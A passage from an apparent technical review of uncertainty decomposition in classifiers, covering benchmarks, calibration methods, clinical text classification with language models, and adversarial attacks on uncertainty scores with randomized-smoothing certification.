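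The measures differ more in how much uncertainty they assign to the data. For the set, B's data uncertainty comes entirely from network 1, the most confident of the five. Without that network, it would rise from 0.394 to 0.639 nats.

Changing the loss doesn't help with the eight wolves, which are a harder test. The share of total uncertainty counted as data uncertainty is 87% with logarithmic loss, 91% with squared error and 99.8% with zero-one loss. With the Wasserstein distance, data uncertainty is also 99.8% of the total, but model uncertainty is 67%, so the two overlap heavily.

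Using a set of probabilities avoids the false precision. If the team keeps only the upper 95% of its belief, the wolf probability lies between 0.72 and 1, and the data uncertainty lies between 0 and 0.86 bits. That range includes the true value of zero, but it is too wide for the team to judge whether more labels would help. It also depends on an arbitrary cutoff, since keeping 99% of the belief extends the range to 0.97 bits.

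## Choosing a score for a task and testing the split

The measures in the last section differ mainly in how much uncertainty they assign to the data. Many users of a classifier need only a ranking of inputs, and different tasks call for different rankings.

### Which score for which task

To catch wrong answers, the survey team can rank pictures by total uncertainty or by one minus the highest average probability. If the average probabilities are correct, the best guess is wrong half the time on both A and B. Ranking by mutual information would put A among the safest pictures, as would ranking by the total variance that Franzen and Pourkamali-Anaraki used to decide when to abstain on DermaMNIST.

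A score for unfamiliar inputs should stay low on A, because the training set contains plenty of blurred pictures. Mutual information and the precision of a Dirichlet network can both do this, but total uncertainty can't. The same reasoning applies to choosing what to label, since more labels would help with B but not with A.

Predicting where annotators will disagree means estimating the entropy of the true class probabilities. If the second-order distribution is right, expected entropy has the lowest expected squared error of any estimate.

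| Task | Score to try first | A | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catching wrong answers | one minus the top average probability, or total uncertainty | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Spotting unfamiliar inputs | mutual information, or low precision | 0.002 | 0.230 |
| Choosing what to label | mutual information | 0.002 | 0.230 |
| Predicting annotator disagreement | expected entropy | 1.027 | 0.800 |

The experiments support the first row well and the others less well.

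### Nineteen methods on ImageNet

Mucsányi, Kirchhof and Oh (2024) ran the broadest test of whether the two parts serve separate purposes, in *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement*. They reimplemented nineteen methods and evaluated them on thirteen tasks, using ImageNet and CIFAR-10. On ImageNet, they left out one method that was unstable and needed too much memory, and trained each of the others for 50 more epochs from the same pretrained ResNet-50.

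Twelve of the methods, including deep ensembles, dropout, the Laplace approximation, evidential networks and Posterior Networks, produce a second-order distribution. For each, Mucsányi and colleagues computed expected entropy and mutual information on every test image and compared how the two scores ranked the images. On ImageNet, the rank correlation was between 0.78 and 0.99 for all twelve. On CIFAR-10, it was at least 0.88 for eleven of them. So images with high "data uncertainty" usually had high "model uncertainty" too.

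Some of this correlation is real, because ambiguous images are rarer in ImageNet's training data and models therefore also know less about them. To see how much, Mucsányi and colleagues used a related decomposition and correlated the models' estimated model uncertainty with the disagreement between human annotators. The correlation was at most 0.45, well below 0.78.

Arithmetic probably explains part of the rest. Expected entropy and mutual information can't exceed the total entropy, so both are close to zero on every image that is easy for the model. Evidential networks have an additional problem. If such a network assigns all its evidence to one of three classes, then as the evidence grows from 1 to 10 to 100 units, expected entropy falls from 0.833 to 0.471 to 0.101 nats, and mutual information from 0.206 to 0.065 to 0.008. Both scores depend only on the amount of evidence here, so they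 rank these inputs identically, whatever the real causes of the uncertainty.

The winners on ImageNet differed from task to task:

| Task | Best methods | How the others did |
|---|---|---|
| Spotting corrupted images | Mahalanobis, then shallow ensemble | the lowest AUROC was 0.675 |
| Predicting annotator disagreement | evidential network, then Posterior Network | nearly all rank correlations were between 0.37 and 0.46 |
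| Catching errors | evidential network, then Posterior Network | most were within 0.014 AUROC of an ordinary network |
| Abstaining | deep ensemble | only a few beat an ordinary network |
| Calibration | Laplace approximation | large differences between methods |

The Mahalanobis method measures how far an input's internal features lie from clusters of training features. A shallow ensemble is one network with several output layers.

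The Mahalanobis method did best on the first task after training on corruptions of the same severity as those in the test, but it lost this advantage at the next severity level. The task is also an imperfect test of model uncertainty, because many corruptions blur or obscure the picture and so add data uncertainty, as in input A.

Evidential networks caught errors well partly because they made more of them. Their advantage disappeared among models of similar accuracy. They also did worse at abstaining, where the score depends on accuracy. Across all methods, those that were better at catching errors also tended to be better at predicting annotator disagreement (a correlation of 0.76), but not at spotting corrupted images (−0.25).

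Mucsányi and colleagues tried up to fourteen ways of computing a score from each distribution and reported the best one for each task, so these results compare methods rather than scores. The best score for detecting corrupted images was often not mutual information. When they used expected entropy and mutual information instead, the shallow ensemble performed only as well as an ordinary network on this task.

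They recommend combining separate estimators instead of splitting one distribution. The Mahalanobis score and the entropy of an ordinary network had a rank correlation of 0.15, and the Mahalanobis score was unrelated to annotator disagreement. The survey team could use the Mahalanobis score to flag strange coats and the entropy to flag probable errors.

Results on small data sets are a poor guide to this choice. On nine of the thirteen tasks, the rankings of methods on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet had a correlation below 0.5. As corruption grew more severe, ImageNet models could still distinguish correct predictions from incorrect ones even when accuracy fell below 25%, while CIFAR-10 models lost this ability as their accuracy fell.

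### The 2026 benchmark and the case for total uncertainty

*probly* (Hofman, Damke and colleagues, 2026) presents a software library for uncertainty methods and a new benchmark that uses it. To test abstaining on ImageNet, they ranked images by total uncertainty for every method that defines it. A single ordinary network was again hard to beat, and evidential and Posterior Networks did consistently worse. This matches the older benchmark's results on abstaining, although evidential networks had looked strong there at catching errors.

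Hofman and colleagues tested unfamiliar inputs with photographs of textures and of plants and animals from outside ImageNet, which avoids the problem with blur. The choice of method mattered more for this task. Deep ensembles and some methods based on sets of probabilities clearly outperformed the single network, while evidential and Posterior Networks were among the worst. A team therefore has more reason to use an ensemble if it wants to flag unfamiliar inputs than if it only wants to abstain.

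The most surprising results come from labelling, where Hofman and colleagues trained small networks on two tabular data sets, starting with 1,000 labelled rows and adding 1,000 more in each of ten rounds. No method beat an ordinary network with margin sampling, which picks the inputs with the smallest gap between the two highest probabilities. Most didn't even beat the ordinary network with randomly chosen rows. Within each method, total uncertainty consistently worked better than model uncertainty. On CIFAR-10, total uncertainty worked at least as well as model uncertainty. Ensembles led there mostly because they were better classifiers, since even with random selection they matched an ordinary network with margin sampling.

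This conflicts with the argument for BALD, that mutual information avoids wasting labels on noise. Hofman and colleagues suspect that data uncertainty is high near the boundaries between classes, where labels are useful anyway. They also suggest that the model uncertainty estimates may be too poor to show the benefit. Batch size could matter too. Mutual information measures the value of one more label, whereas a batch of the 1,000 highest-scoring inputs may contain many near-duplicates whose labels provide much the same information.

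Margin sampling gives A and B the same gap of 0.2, so it would keep selecting blurred pictures for labelling. If the survey has many blurred pictures, mutual information is still worth trying. The team can test this by hiding the labels of pictures it has already labelled, then selecting from them separately by mutual information, margin sampling and random choice.

### Five tests of the split

Five tests can give better evidence than a good score on one task that expected entropy measures data uncertainty and mutual information measures model uncertainty. The first three require retraining, and the first two should use the same held-out pictures at every step.

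| Test | Expected result | Sign of failure |
|---|---|---|
| Add training data | mutual information falls and expected entropy levels off | mutual information stays constant or rises |
| Add label noise | expected entropy rises by a known amount and mutual information barely changes | both rise by similar proportions |
| Hold out a class | mutual information is higher on the missing class than on ambiguous known pictures | AUROC near or below 0.5 |
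| Collect repeated human labels | expected entropy tracks disagreement between people | total uncertainty or mutual information tracks it better |
| Correlate the two scores | a moderate correlation that the data can explain | nearly identical rankings |

For the first test, the team trains on 10%, 30% and 100% of its pictures, keeping the number of networks fixed because larger ensembles give higher mutual information. Shen and colleagues found that Dirichlet networks with a fixed penalty fail this test. A fall in expected entropy is weaker evidence of a fault, because it can happen even with a perfect Bayesian learner, as with the eight wolves.

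The second test replaces a fraction of the training labels with random ones, so the right answer is known. If 30% of the labels are random draws from three classes, the class probabilities for a clear wolf become (0.8, 0.1, 0.1), and its expected entropy should rise from zero towards 0.639 nats. Mutual information may also rise a little, because noisy labels are less informative. If we start from Dir(1, 1, 1) and add the counts from 100 labels for such pictures, the noise raises expected entropy from 0.101 to 0.657 nats and mutual information from 0.0082 to 0.0096 nats.

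*Not Just How Much, But Where* measures this with the percentage change in model uncertainty divided by the percentage change in data uncertainty. This ratio should ideally be near zero, as it is for the label counter (0.03), and the paper treats values above 0.3 as substantial contamination. For Bayesian networks trained end to end with a low-rank approximation of the posterior, the ratio was at most 0.04 on Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10. On Fashion-MNIST, it was 0.11 with a full-rank approximation and 0.10 with dropout. When only the last part of the low-rank network was Bayesian and the rest was a frozen pretrained network, the ratio was between 0.74 and 1.83 on CIFAR-10.

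The paper suggests that the high correlations in the ImageNet benchmark partly reflect this kind of training. That is plausible, but the ratio compares averages at different noise levels, while the correlation compares individual images at one noise level. A model can therefore pass the ratio test and fail the correlation test.

To hold out a class, the team trains on wolves and dogs only and then tests the networks on foxes. It should compare the foxes with both blurred and clear wolves and dogs, since almost any uncertainty score separates a fox from a clear picture of a wolf or dog. Comparing average scores isn't enough. In another experiment from *Not Just How Much, But Where*, a network trained on intensive-care patients had to recognize newborns as unfamiliar. Total variance had the largest ratio of average scores between the groups, 1.71 against 1.61 for mutual information. But its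 AUROC was lower, 0.778 against 0.802, because the two groups' scores overlapped more.

Human labels allow a direct check of expected entropy, but the entropy of a few votes is far too low. Two biologists who label pictures like A independently disagree 62% of the time, and the entropy of two votes is either zero or 0.693 nats, so the average is 0.43 nats, while the true entropy is 1.03. This bias matters less for rankings than for absolute values, but tied vote entropies also keep the best possible rank correlation below one. Hofman and colleagues use the votes to approximate the true class probabilities and to check whether a predicted set of probability vectors contains the right one. Repeated labels can also test mutual information if we group pictures with similar predictions, as in higher-order calibration.

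The fifth test is the easiest to run but the hardest to interpret. *Not Just How Much, But Where* cites a proof by de Jong and colleagues that valid estimates of the two uncertainties must be correlated, so a correlation above zero isn't a fault in itself. Comparing only pictures with the same total uncertainty doesn't help, because the two parts add up to that total and their correlation would be −1 for any model.

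It is more useful to run the third and fourth tests with mutual information, expected entropy and their sum, total uncertainty. The split is worth keeping if mutual information is best at finding the foxes and expected entropy is best at predicting the biologists' disagreement. If total uncertainty does as well on both, the team can drop the split.

### Epistemic calibration

A calibrated classifier's probabilities match observed frequencies. If it gives a thousand pictures a wolf probability of 0.5, about 500 of them show wolves. But if half of these pictures are like A, with wolves in 60% of them, and half are like B, with wolves in 40%, the errors cancel and the classifier still counts as calibrated.

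Hoarau proposes a stricter condition, called epistemic calibration, for two-class problems. Among all inputs that receive the same second-order distribution, not just the same mean, the frequency f of the event must equal that distribution's mean. The example above fails this condition because A and B have different spreads and so belong to different groups.

Hoarau also states the condition in terms of variance. If φ is a probability drawn from the second-order distribution, then

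average of (f − φ)² = (f − mean)² + variance.

The model is epistemically calibrated exactly when the left-hand side equals the variance. To measure the error for an ensemble:

1. Sort the inputs into groups for which all the networks give similar predictions, for example with a clustering algorithm.
2. In each group, compute the frequency of the event and each network's average prediction.
3. Average the squared differences between the frequency and the networks' predictions, and subtract the average variance between networks.
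4. Take the absolute value, and average over the groups, weighted by size.

B's five wolf probabilities are 0.9, 0.1, 0.8, 0.2 and 0.5, and their variance is 0.10. If 40% of the pictures in B's group show wolves, the average squared difference between these probabilities and 0.4 is 0.11, so the error is 0.01.

This 0.01 is (0.4 − 0.5)², the squared error of the mean. If the networks disagreed half as much around the same mean, the variance would be 0.025, the average squared difference would be 0.035, and the error would still be 0.01. The test finds wrong averages that ordinary calibration misses, but it can't show whether the networks disagree by the right amount, because it uses only one label per input.

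Hoarau applied the measure to ten yes-or-no problems made from CIFAR-10. The error was 0.01 or less for dropout, deep ensembles and a Laplace approximation, and about 0.04 for a random forest. For Bayesian logistic regression, it was near zero on nine of the problems but 0.24 on trucks. The forest's error may be partly an artefact, because individual trees vary a lot from one input to the next, and averaging each tree's predictions over a group removes some of this variation from the squared differences but not from the average variance. On artificial data, the forest's error fell from 0.07 with ten training examples to 0.007 with more than fifty.

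In an epistemically calibrated model, the spread gives no information about the label beyond what the mean gives. The survey team can test this by taking pictures with the same average wolf probability and comparing how often the label is wolf when the networks agree and when they disagree. If the frequencies differ, the averages need a correction that depends on the disagreement.

### Calibrating both parts with two constants

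*JUCAL* makes this kind of correction for an ensemble that is already trained. The usual remedy for poor calibration is temperature scaling, which divides the raw scores by a constant. Applied to the ensemble's average prediction, it makes all predictions more confident or all of them less so. The JUCAL method uses two constants. If f(m) is the vector of raw scores from network m and f̄ is the average over the networks, the new scores are

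((1 − c2) f̄ + c2 f(m)) / c1.

The constant c1 is a temperature for each network. Values of c2 above one move the networks' scores further apart, and values below one bring them closer together. The method applies softmax to the new scores, averages the resulting probabilities, and chooses the constants that maximize the likelihood of a calibration set's true labels. A grid search is enough, and it took a few minutes on an ordinary processor.

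Suppose two networks must decide whether a picture shows a wolf. Their raw scores for wolf are 2.0 and 2.2 on a familiar picture, and 0.5 and 3.7 on a strange one. Both pairs average 2.1. The table shows the averaged wolf probability.

| Picture | Before | With c1 = 0.8 and c2 = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 0.89 | 0.93 |
| Strange | 0.80 | 0.60 |

The familiar picture becomes more certain and the strange one less certain, which no single temperature applied to the average could achieve.

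*JUCAL* tests the method mainly on text classification, using stored predictions of fine-tuned language models with 17 to 770 million parameters. Compared with the best existing calibration methods, the method reduced the negative log-likelihood of the true labels by up to 15% and the size of prediction sets (lists of labels chosen to include the right one with high probability) by up to 20%. On most data sets, five models calibrated this way beat fifty models with ordinary temperature scaling. Part of the benefit comes from scaling each network before averaging, since using c1 alone also improved the ranking of inputs and shrank the prediction sets.

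The method also did well on the first of the five tests. When the training data grew from 10% to 100%, mutual information fell on all six data sets for ensembles of fifty and on five of the six for ensembles of five. Expected entropy usually showed no clear trend.

Labels still can't reveal the spread of a single prediction. They determine c2 only because the method assumes that one factor corrects the disagreement everywhere and that this factor affects the averages. The calibration set must therefore include some inputs on which the networks disagree. If the survey team calibrated only on familiar animals, c2 would have almost no effect on the likelihood, and its value would be mostly due to chance. *JUCAL* also notes that the scales of the two uncertainties differ between data sets in ways that need more research, so the values aren't yet a reliable guide to how much more data to collect.

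### When one mistake costs more than another

Mutual information treats every class alike, but mistaking a wolf for a dog may harm the survey far more than mistaking a dog for a fox. The class terms from the variance approximation, σk²/(2μ̄k), show which classes the networks disagree about. *Not Just How Much, But Where* uses them to decide which eye photographs a doctor should check for diabetic retinopathy.

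The data were 39,970 photographs in four grades, of which the two most severe require treatment. A Bayesian network made 30 predictions per photograph, and the system deferred the photographs with the highest scores. For the 80% of photographs that the system kept, the table shows the proportion of severe cases that the network called safe.

| Deferral score | Severe cases missed |
|---|---|
| Largest class term among the severe grades | 30.2% |
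| Mutual information | 33.9% |
| Total uncertainty | 40.1% |
| Summed variance of the severe grades | 40.9% |

The class term reduced missed cases by 34.7% compared with mutual information, averaged over all deferral rates. Variance did badly because the most severe grade had an average probability of about 0.06, which keeps its variance small even when the predictions differ. Dividing by μ̄k compensates for this.

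The class terms also distinguish between mistakes that have nearly the same mutual information. When the network mistook the most severe grade for a healthy eye, the disagreement was mainly about the grade in between. When it underestimated the severity by only one grade, the term for a healthy eye was higher.

The best score depended on how the predictions were made, however. With dropout, the class term was hardly better than mutual information. A second score from the same paper did best there and with an ensemble of five. It adds up, over every pair of a safe class i and a critical class j,

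√(Ci × Cj) × max(0, −ρij),

where C is the class term and ρij is the correlation between the two class probabilities across predictions. The score is high when the networks trade probability between a safe class and a critical one. If wolf is the critical class, it is about 0.14 for B and 0.001 for A.

The ten scores in the experiment leave out an obvious baseline. Whether the system misses a severe case depends on the average probabilities, so it could defer photographs that it would call safe but that have a high total probability for the severe grades. Until someone tests this baseline, a team with unequal costs should start with the expected cost of each decision and use the class terms mainly to find out which classes need more data.

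The class terms also become unreliable when a class has a very low average probability and its predictions are skewed. On CIFAR-100, the sum of the terms exceeded the exact mutual information by 17% in one model and 89% in another. Using only the critical class's term can make unfamiliar inputs harder to detect. In the test with newborns, the term for mortality alone had an AUROC of 0.740, compared with 0.815 for the sum over both classes.

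### Language models as classifiers

A language model can sort texts into fixed classes, but its probabilities are often poorly calibrated, and a single model provides no second-order distribution. *Uncertainty-Aware Calibrated Clinical Text Classification with Large Language Models* (Sharma, Patel and colleagues, 2025, revised 2026) builds one by having a language model write synthetic case descriptions for each possible diagnosis. An embedding model turns these descriptions and the real case into vectors, and the method gives more weight to diagnoses whose descriptions resemble the real case.

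One version yields a single probability for each diagnosis. Another represents a second-order distribution with 100 weighted probability vectors, from which Sharma and colleagues compute expected entropy and mutual information. They also fit a Dirichlet to the vectors by matching moments and train a small network to output its parameters directly. For these training targets, they estimate the precision from the first class alone. On picture B, that rule would give a precision of 1.5 if wolf were listed first and 13.5 if fox were listed first.

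On 669 published case reports with seven diagnoses, using the language model Mistral, the simulated distributions had a median total uncertainty of 1.15 bits, of which only 0.08 was mutual information. The small network had lower mutual information, 0.03 bits, and higher precision, 133 instead of 85. Sharma and colleagues conclude that the small network, though faster, suppresses some of the model uncertainty, and they recommend the slower simulation when the split matters.

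The split between data and model uncertainty may not mean quite the same here as it does for a classifier trained on labels. To score a probability vector, the method blends the average embeddings of the diagnoses in those proportions and measures the distance from the blend to the embedding of the real case. A vector of (0.5, 0.5) therefore fits a text that lies halfway between two diagnoses, which needn't mean that half of such patients have each disease. Repeated diagnoses of the same cases could show how far the blend proportions differ from the disease frequencies.

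The simplest version was best at catching errors. Averaged over six language models, its entropy separated wrong from right diagnoses with an AUROC of 0.923, compared with 0.875 for the version with a second-order distribution and 0.760 for the language models' own softmax probabilities. This fits the rule that error detection needs only the average prediction. The simulation may not be necessary either. With Mistral, a basic classifier that compared embeddings reached 0.950 after temperature scaling on labelled cases, compared with 0.922 for the simplest simulation.

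The first version also gave high entropy to symptoms that belonged to none of six listed diagnoses, about 2.5 bits out of a maximum of 2.58. But on a set of mouth lesions, every error it made was to mistake cancer for a harmless cyst, and it gave the wrong diagnosis an average probability of 0.889. The language model's descriptions and the embeddings shared a bias, so the uncertainty was low in cases where a doctor needed a warning.

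Free-text questions add another difficulty, because several answers may be valid. Tomov, Fuchsgruber and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Certainty*, built two sets of ambiguous questions with known distributions of correct answers. Uncertainty estimates that worked well on questions with a single answer were close to random on these. Tomov and colleagues point out that researchers usually test such estimates on unambiguous questions.

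The problem doesn't show up in those tests because a question with one correct answer has no data uncertainty, so any variation in the model's answers comes from model uncertainty. When a question has two equally good answers, a model that has learned both and gives each half the time has an entropy of 0.693 nats, the same as a model that splits evenly between the right answer and a wrong one on a question with only one correct answer.

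*MAQA* (2024) had already found that uncertainty estimates get worse on questions with several answers, but the drop was much smaller on AmbigQA, an older set of ambiguous questions. *MAQA* attributes this to most AmbigQA questions really calling for one answer, and to models responding accordingly. A test set labeled "ambiguous" can therefore contain little data uncertainty. This makes the fourth test the most important of the five for a language model that answers in free text, and it requires questions for which the proportions of valid answers are known.

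## How the uncertainty scores hold up under attack

The tests in the last section used inputs that nobody had chosen to mislead the classifier. An attacker who can alter the pictures can search for small changes that defeat it, often too small for a person to notice. A label attack is meant to change the predicted class, for example so that a wolf is classified as a dog. A score attack is meant to change the uncertainty score, and may leave the predicted class unchanged.

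Suppose an attacker alters picture B until all five networks output (0.5, 0.3, 0.2). The average vector, the answer "wolf" and the total uncertainty of 1.030 nats all stay the same. But mutual information falls from 0.230 to zero, so the picture with the strange coat is no longer sent to the biologist. An attacker could also alter picture A to make the networks disagree, which would send a blurred picture to the biologist for no reason. Ledda, Scodeller and colleagues (2024) describe both goals in *On the Robustness of Adversarial Training Against Uncertainty Attacks*. Lowering the score lets through inputs that a person should have checked, and raising it can overload the people who check them.

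### The hope that altered inputs would stand out

In 2018, Smith and Gal proposed using mutual information to detect images altered to change the predicted class. They expected these images to lie away from the training data, where networks sampled with dropout should disagree. Malinin and Gales hoped to detect attacks in a similar way with Prior Networks in their 2019 paper on the reversed divergence. An attacker would then have to change the class while keeping the uncertainty low, which should be harder than changing the class alone.

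The scores are vulnerable because training makes the networks agree on familiar inputs but doesn't force them to disagree everywhere else. An attacker can search for inputs on which the networks agree on the wrong answer, whereas a fox that wanders past the camera isn't selected for its low score. If all five networks output (0.02, 0.96, 0.02) for an altered wolf, mutual information is zero and total uncertainty is only 0.196 nats.

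Smith and Gal's experiment on pictures of cats and dogs seemed to support the idea, but *Attacking Bayes* (Feng, Rudner and colleagues, 2024) reports several errors in its code. One was applying softmax twice. The second softmax turns probabilities of 0.99 and 0.01 into 0.73 and 0.27, which distorts the signal that guides the attack and can make the attack weaker than intended. Other errors affected the cropping of the noisy comparison images and the network's normalization. As a result, the detector accepted the noisy images and rejected both clean and attacked ones, which made its overall results look good.

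After Feng and colleagues corrected the errors, rejecting the most uncertain images no longer improved accuracy, and mutual information had no advantage over total uncertainty.

### Four Dirichlet networks under label attacks

*Evaluating Robustness of Predictive Uncertainty Estimation* (Kopetzki, Charpentier and colleagues, 2020) tested a Posterior Network, a Prior Network with the reversed divergence, a network distilled from an ensemble and an evidential network. The tests used MNIST, CIFAR-10 and two tabular data sets, Sensorless Drive and Segment, the second of which uses 18 measurements to describe small areas of images. The figures below for the main tests match the final 2021 version, reprinted in Charpentier's *Uncertainty Estimation for Independent and Non-Independent Data* (2024).

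They measured the size of a change by its radius, the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all input values. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, scaled between 0 and 1. If a change with radius 0.5 is spread evenly, each value moves by 0.009, or about 2.3 steps on the usual scale from 0 to 255.

The first question was whether low differential entropy still indicates a correct answer after a label attack. The AUC-PR in the table treats correct predictions as the positives, so a random ranking would have an expected AUC-PR equal to the accuracy. The published text describes wrong predictions as the positives, but the values fit only if correct predictions are the positives. The last column is the lowest AUC-PR any ranking could produce at the accuracy under attack.

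| Network, CIFAR-10 | Accuracy, unaltered | Accuracy, radius 0.5 | AUC-PR, unaltered | AUC-PR, radius 0.5 | Lowest possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Posterior Network | 89.5% | 13.2% | 98.7 | 7.8 | 6.9 |
| Prior Network | 88.2% | 54.0% | 92.9 | 37.6 | 33.9 |
| Distilled network | 86.1% | 20.5% | 97.6 | 18.1 | 11.0 |
| Evidential network | 89.8% | 11.5% | 97.9 | 10.2 | 6.0 |

The Posterior Network's score fell from 98.7 to 7.8, mostly because its accuracy fell. Even a random ranking would score only 13.2 under this attack. But 7.8 is almost the lowest possible value, which means that nearly all of the few remaining correct predictions were less certain than the wrong ones. A likely reason is that the attack continues after the predicted class has changed, which makes the wrong predictions confident, while the remaining correct predictions have lost most of their lead over other classes.

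Kopetzki and colleagues also tested whether the uncertainty score can detect altered images. With equal numbers of altered and unaltered images, random guessing gives an AUC-PR of 50, and the lowest possible value is 30.7. On CIFAR-10, the four networks' AUC-PR ranged from 42 to 57 at radius 0.5 and from 32 to 45 at radius 2, although Kopetzki and colleagues had expected larger changes to be easier to detect. At radius 2, the altered images tended to receive lower uncertainty scores than the originals.

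Using mutual information instead barely changed the results for three of the networks. For the Posterior Network, it raised detection at radius 2 from 31.6 to 76.3, according to the 2020 preprint. The attack targeted only the class, so this result doesn't show that mutual information would withstand an attack that also targeted that score.

In another exception, the Prior Network still detected altered MNIST digits with an AUC-PR of 82.9 at radius 4, although the attack had reduced its accuracy to 4.8%. On Sensorless Drive, the Posterior Network's detection score also rose to 85.0 at radius 2, perhaps because its density model works better on tabular data. But at radius 0.5, where accuracy was already down to 4.0%, the score was only 36.9. Testing only with a weaker attack that changes the input in a single step would have hidden this failure, because the score against that attack was 99.9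 at the same radius.

### Attacks on the score itself

In a Dirichlet network, an attack can change the precision without changing the mean. If a small change to B turned its Dir(1.5, 0.9, 0.6) into A's Dir(50, 30, 20), its mutual information would fall from 0.257 to 0.010 nats, but its class probabilities would stay the same.

Kopetzki and colleagues attacked differential entropy to test how well it still separates CIFAR-10 images from SVHN house numbers. They altered either the CIFAR-10 images to look unfamiliar or the SVHN images to look familiar. The table gives the preprint's AUROC values, where 50 is chance.

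| Network | No attack | Familiar images altered, radius 0.5 | Unfamiliar images altered, radius 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Posterior Network | 87.0 | 30.2 | 33.5 |
| Prior Network | 62.4 | 13.8 | 14.8 |
| Distilled network | 87.0 | 29.3 | 26.2 |
| Evidential network | 88.0 | 24.6 | 47.9 |

Altering the familiar images reduced the distilled network's AUC-PR from 82.8 to 28.9. That is close to chance, because only about 28% of the images were positives (CIFAR-10 images). The AUROC, which is more informative here, was 29.3, well below the chance level of 50. Kopetzki and colleagues saw similar falls when they used mutual information or precision.

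The Prior Network already performed poorly before the attack, although Malinin and Gales had reported an AUROC above 98 for their 2018 version on the same two data sets. This discrepancy makes the comparison between the four networks less reliable than the finding that all of them fail.

### Bayesian networks fare little better

Feng and colleagues ran their own tests on networks with a distribution over the weights. They included Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, a sampling method that closely approximates the exact posterior but is too slow for all but small networks. On CIFAR-10, they let the attacks change each pixel value by at most 8 on a scale of 0 to 255. A label attack reduced the accuracy of a dropout network from 94.1% to 4.2%, about the same as for an ordinary network.

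The detection score is the average accuracy on the images that remain after rejecting between 0% and 99% of them in order of total uncertainty. When half the images are altered or unfamiliar, an ideal detector scores 87.5, random rejection scores 50 and the worst detector scores 12.5.

| Method and data | Label attack | Label attack, then score attack | Score attack on unfamiliar images |
|---|---|---|---|
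| Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, MNIST | 63.2 | 60.2 | 47.2 |
| Dropout, MNIST | 24.6 | 27.3 | 20.0 |
| Dropout, CIFAR-10 | 22.9 | 19.7 | 15.3 |
| Function-space variational inference, CIFAR-10 | 20.8 | 20.1 | 15.2 |

The last method, a recent approximation to Bayesian inference, adjusts the distribution of a network's outputs rather than its weights. On CIFAR-10, both methods scored close to the minimum even when the attack ignored uncertainty.

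Hamiltonian Monte Carlo still did better than random rejection against altered MNIST digits, so Feng and colleagues' conclusion that detection failed for every method is too strong. Better inference may help, but this network had only about 100,000 parameters, and the advantage disappeared in the test with unfamiliar images. Since these attacks and detectors used total uncertainty, the table provides little evidence about mutual information. The evidence against mutual information comes from the corrected cats-and-dogs experiment and the Dirichlet networks.

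Random noise barely lowered accuracy, so testing with noise can't replace testing with an attacker. With noise of a similar size added to half the CIFAR-10 images, the dropout network's average accuracy was 99.35%, compared with 99.37% on clean images alone.

### Certifying a score with random noise

A failed attack doesn't prove that a stronger one would fail too. Certification instead gives a limit that holds for every attack up to a certain size. AIhub's *Generalizing randomized smoothing for pointwise certified defenses to data poisoning attacks* (2020) describes a common method, randomized smoothing, which gives each prediction a radius within which it can't change. Kopetzki and colleagues adapted it to the question of whether an input is familiar:

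1. Choose a threshold for the uncertainty score.
2. Make many copies of the input, and add normally distributed noise with standard deviation σ to every value.
3. Run the network on each copy, and take the majority answer, "familiar" or "unfamiliar".
4. From the votes, compute a cautious lower estimate p of the majority's true share.
5. If p is above one half, the certified radius is σ × Φ⁻¹(p), where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function.

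If σ is 0.2 and p is 0.9, the radius is 0.2 × 1.28 = 0.26. The formula works because changing the input by a distance r shifts the whole cloud of noisy copies by r, and the shifted cloud overlaps with the original one. For any network, the majority's share after the shift is at least Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − r/σ), which stays above one half as long as r is smaller than the certified radius. The guarantee applies to the majority answer, not to a single run of the network, and it holds only with high probability because p is estimated from a sample.

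Smoothing requires running the network many times per input. For certifying the predicted class, the Laplace bridge can reduce this computation. A linear approximation propagates the noise to the raw scores, and the bridge converts the resulting distribution into a Dirichlet. Sampling from that Dirichlet takes much less computation than running the network.

### Robust training and the threshold

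Kopetzki and colleagues also tried to make the networks more robust by adding altered images to the training data. In the preprint, they compare images altered by random noise, label attacks and score attacks. The table gives the percentage of images that the smoothed detector classified correctly with a certificate, for σ = 0.2. In each cell, the first number is for familiar images (CIFAR-10) and the second for unfamiliar ones (SVHN).

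| Added training images | Posterior Network | Prior Network | Distilled network | Evidential network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22 / 99 | 98 / 0 | 89 / 9 | 58 / 48 |
| Random noise | 52 / 93 | 1 / 99 | 58 / 88 | 57 / 74 |
| Label attacks | 51 / 45 | 0 / 100 | 34 / 62 | 84 / 8 |
| Score attacks | 6 / 100 | 0 / 100 | 4 / 100 | 23 / 92 |

The Prior Network trained on score attacks behaves like a detector that labels every image unfamiliar. Such a detector would score 0 / 100, and no attack could change its output. At σ = 0.5, the same training method gave 100 / 0.

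The threshold probably explains these jumps. Kopetzki and colleagues chose it for each network to give the best accuracy on validation images. If smoothing noise or altered training images then raise both groups' scores, familiar images cross the threshold and become less robust, while unfamiliar ones move further above it and become more robust. Training on random noise gave a better balance for three of the four networks, but familiar images still did worse than unfamiliar ones.

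A certificate also guarantees only that the answer is stable, not that it is right. After training on score attacks, the smoothed distilled network certified 95.5% of the CIFAR-10 images as unfamiliar, which is wrong.

The published version by Kopetzki and colleagues (2021) uses the median score of the noisy copies instead of a threshold. A change of size r to the image can't move this median outside the range between the Φ(−r/σ) and Φ(r/σ) percentiles of the original noisy scores. If r equals σ, these are the 16th and 84th percentiles. To compute the worst-case AUC-PR, the method gives every familiar image its highest possible score and every unfamiliar image its lowest.

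These guarantees were weak. For the Posterior Network under a score attack of radius 0.1 on familiar images, the measured AUC-PR was 56.6 and the guaranteed minimum was 35.0. With equal numbers of familiar and unfamiliar images, as in this test, no ranking can score below 30.7. At radius 0.5, the guaranteed minimum was also 30.7, which would hold without any certificate.

Kopetzki and colleagues conclude that median smoothing makes the scores significantly more robust. At radius 0.5, it improved the Posterior Network's score, but not enough to make it usable. The AUC-PR was 22.4 without smoothing, where chance was about 28, and 50.6 with smoothing, where chance was 50. The two values aren't directly comparable because the chance levels differ, but relative to chance, the score went from ranking most pairs wrongly to ranking them about as well as random guessing.

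Smoothing sometimes made label attacks harder to detect. At radius 0.1, it lowered the Posterior Network's AUC-PR from 63.4 to 50.4. Adding altered images to the training data on top of smoothing had no consistent effect. In a retrospective, Charpentier describes the gains from both methods as small and the problem as unsolved.

### Classifiers trained to resist label attacks

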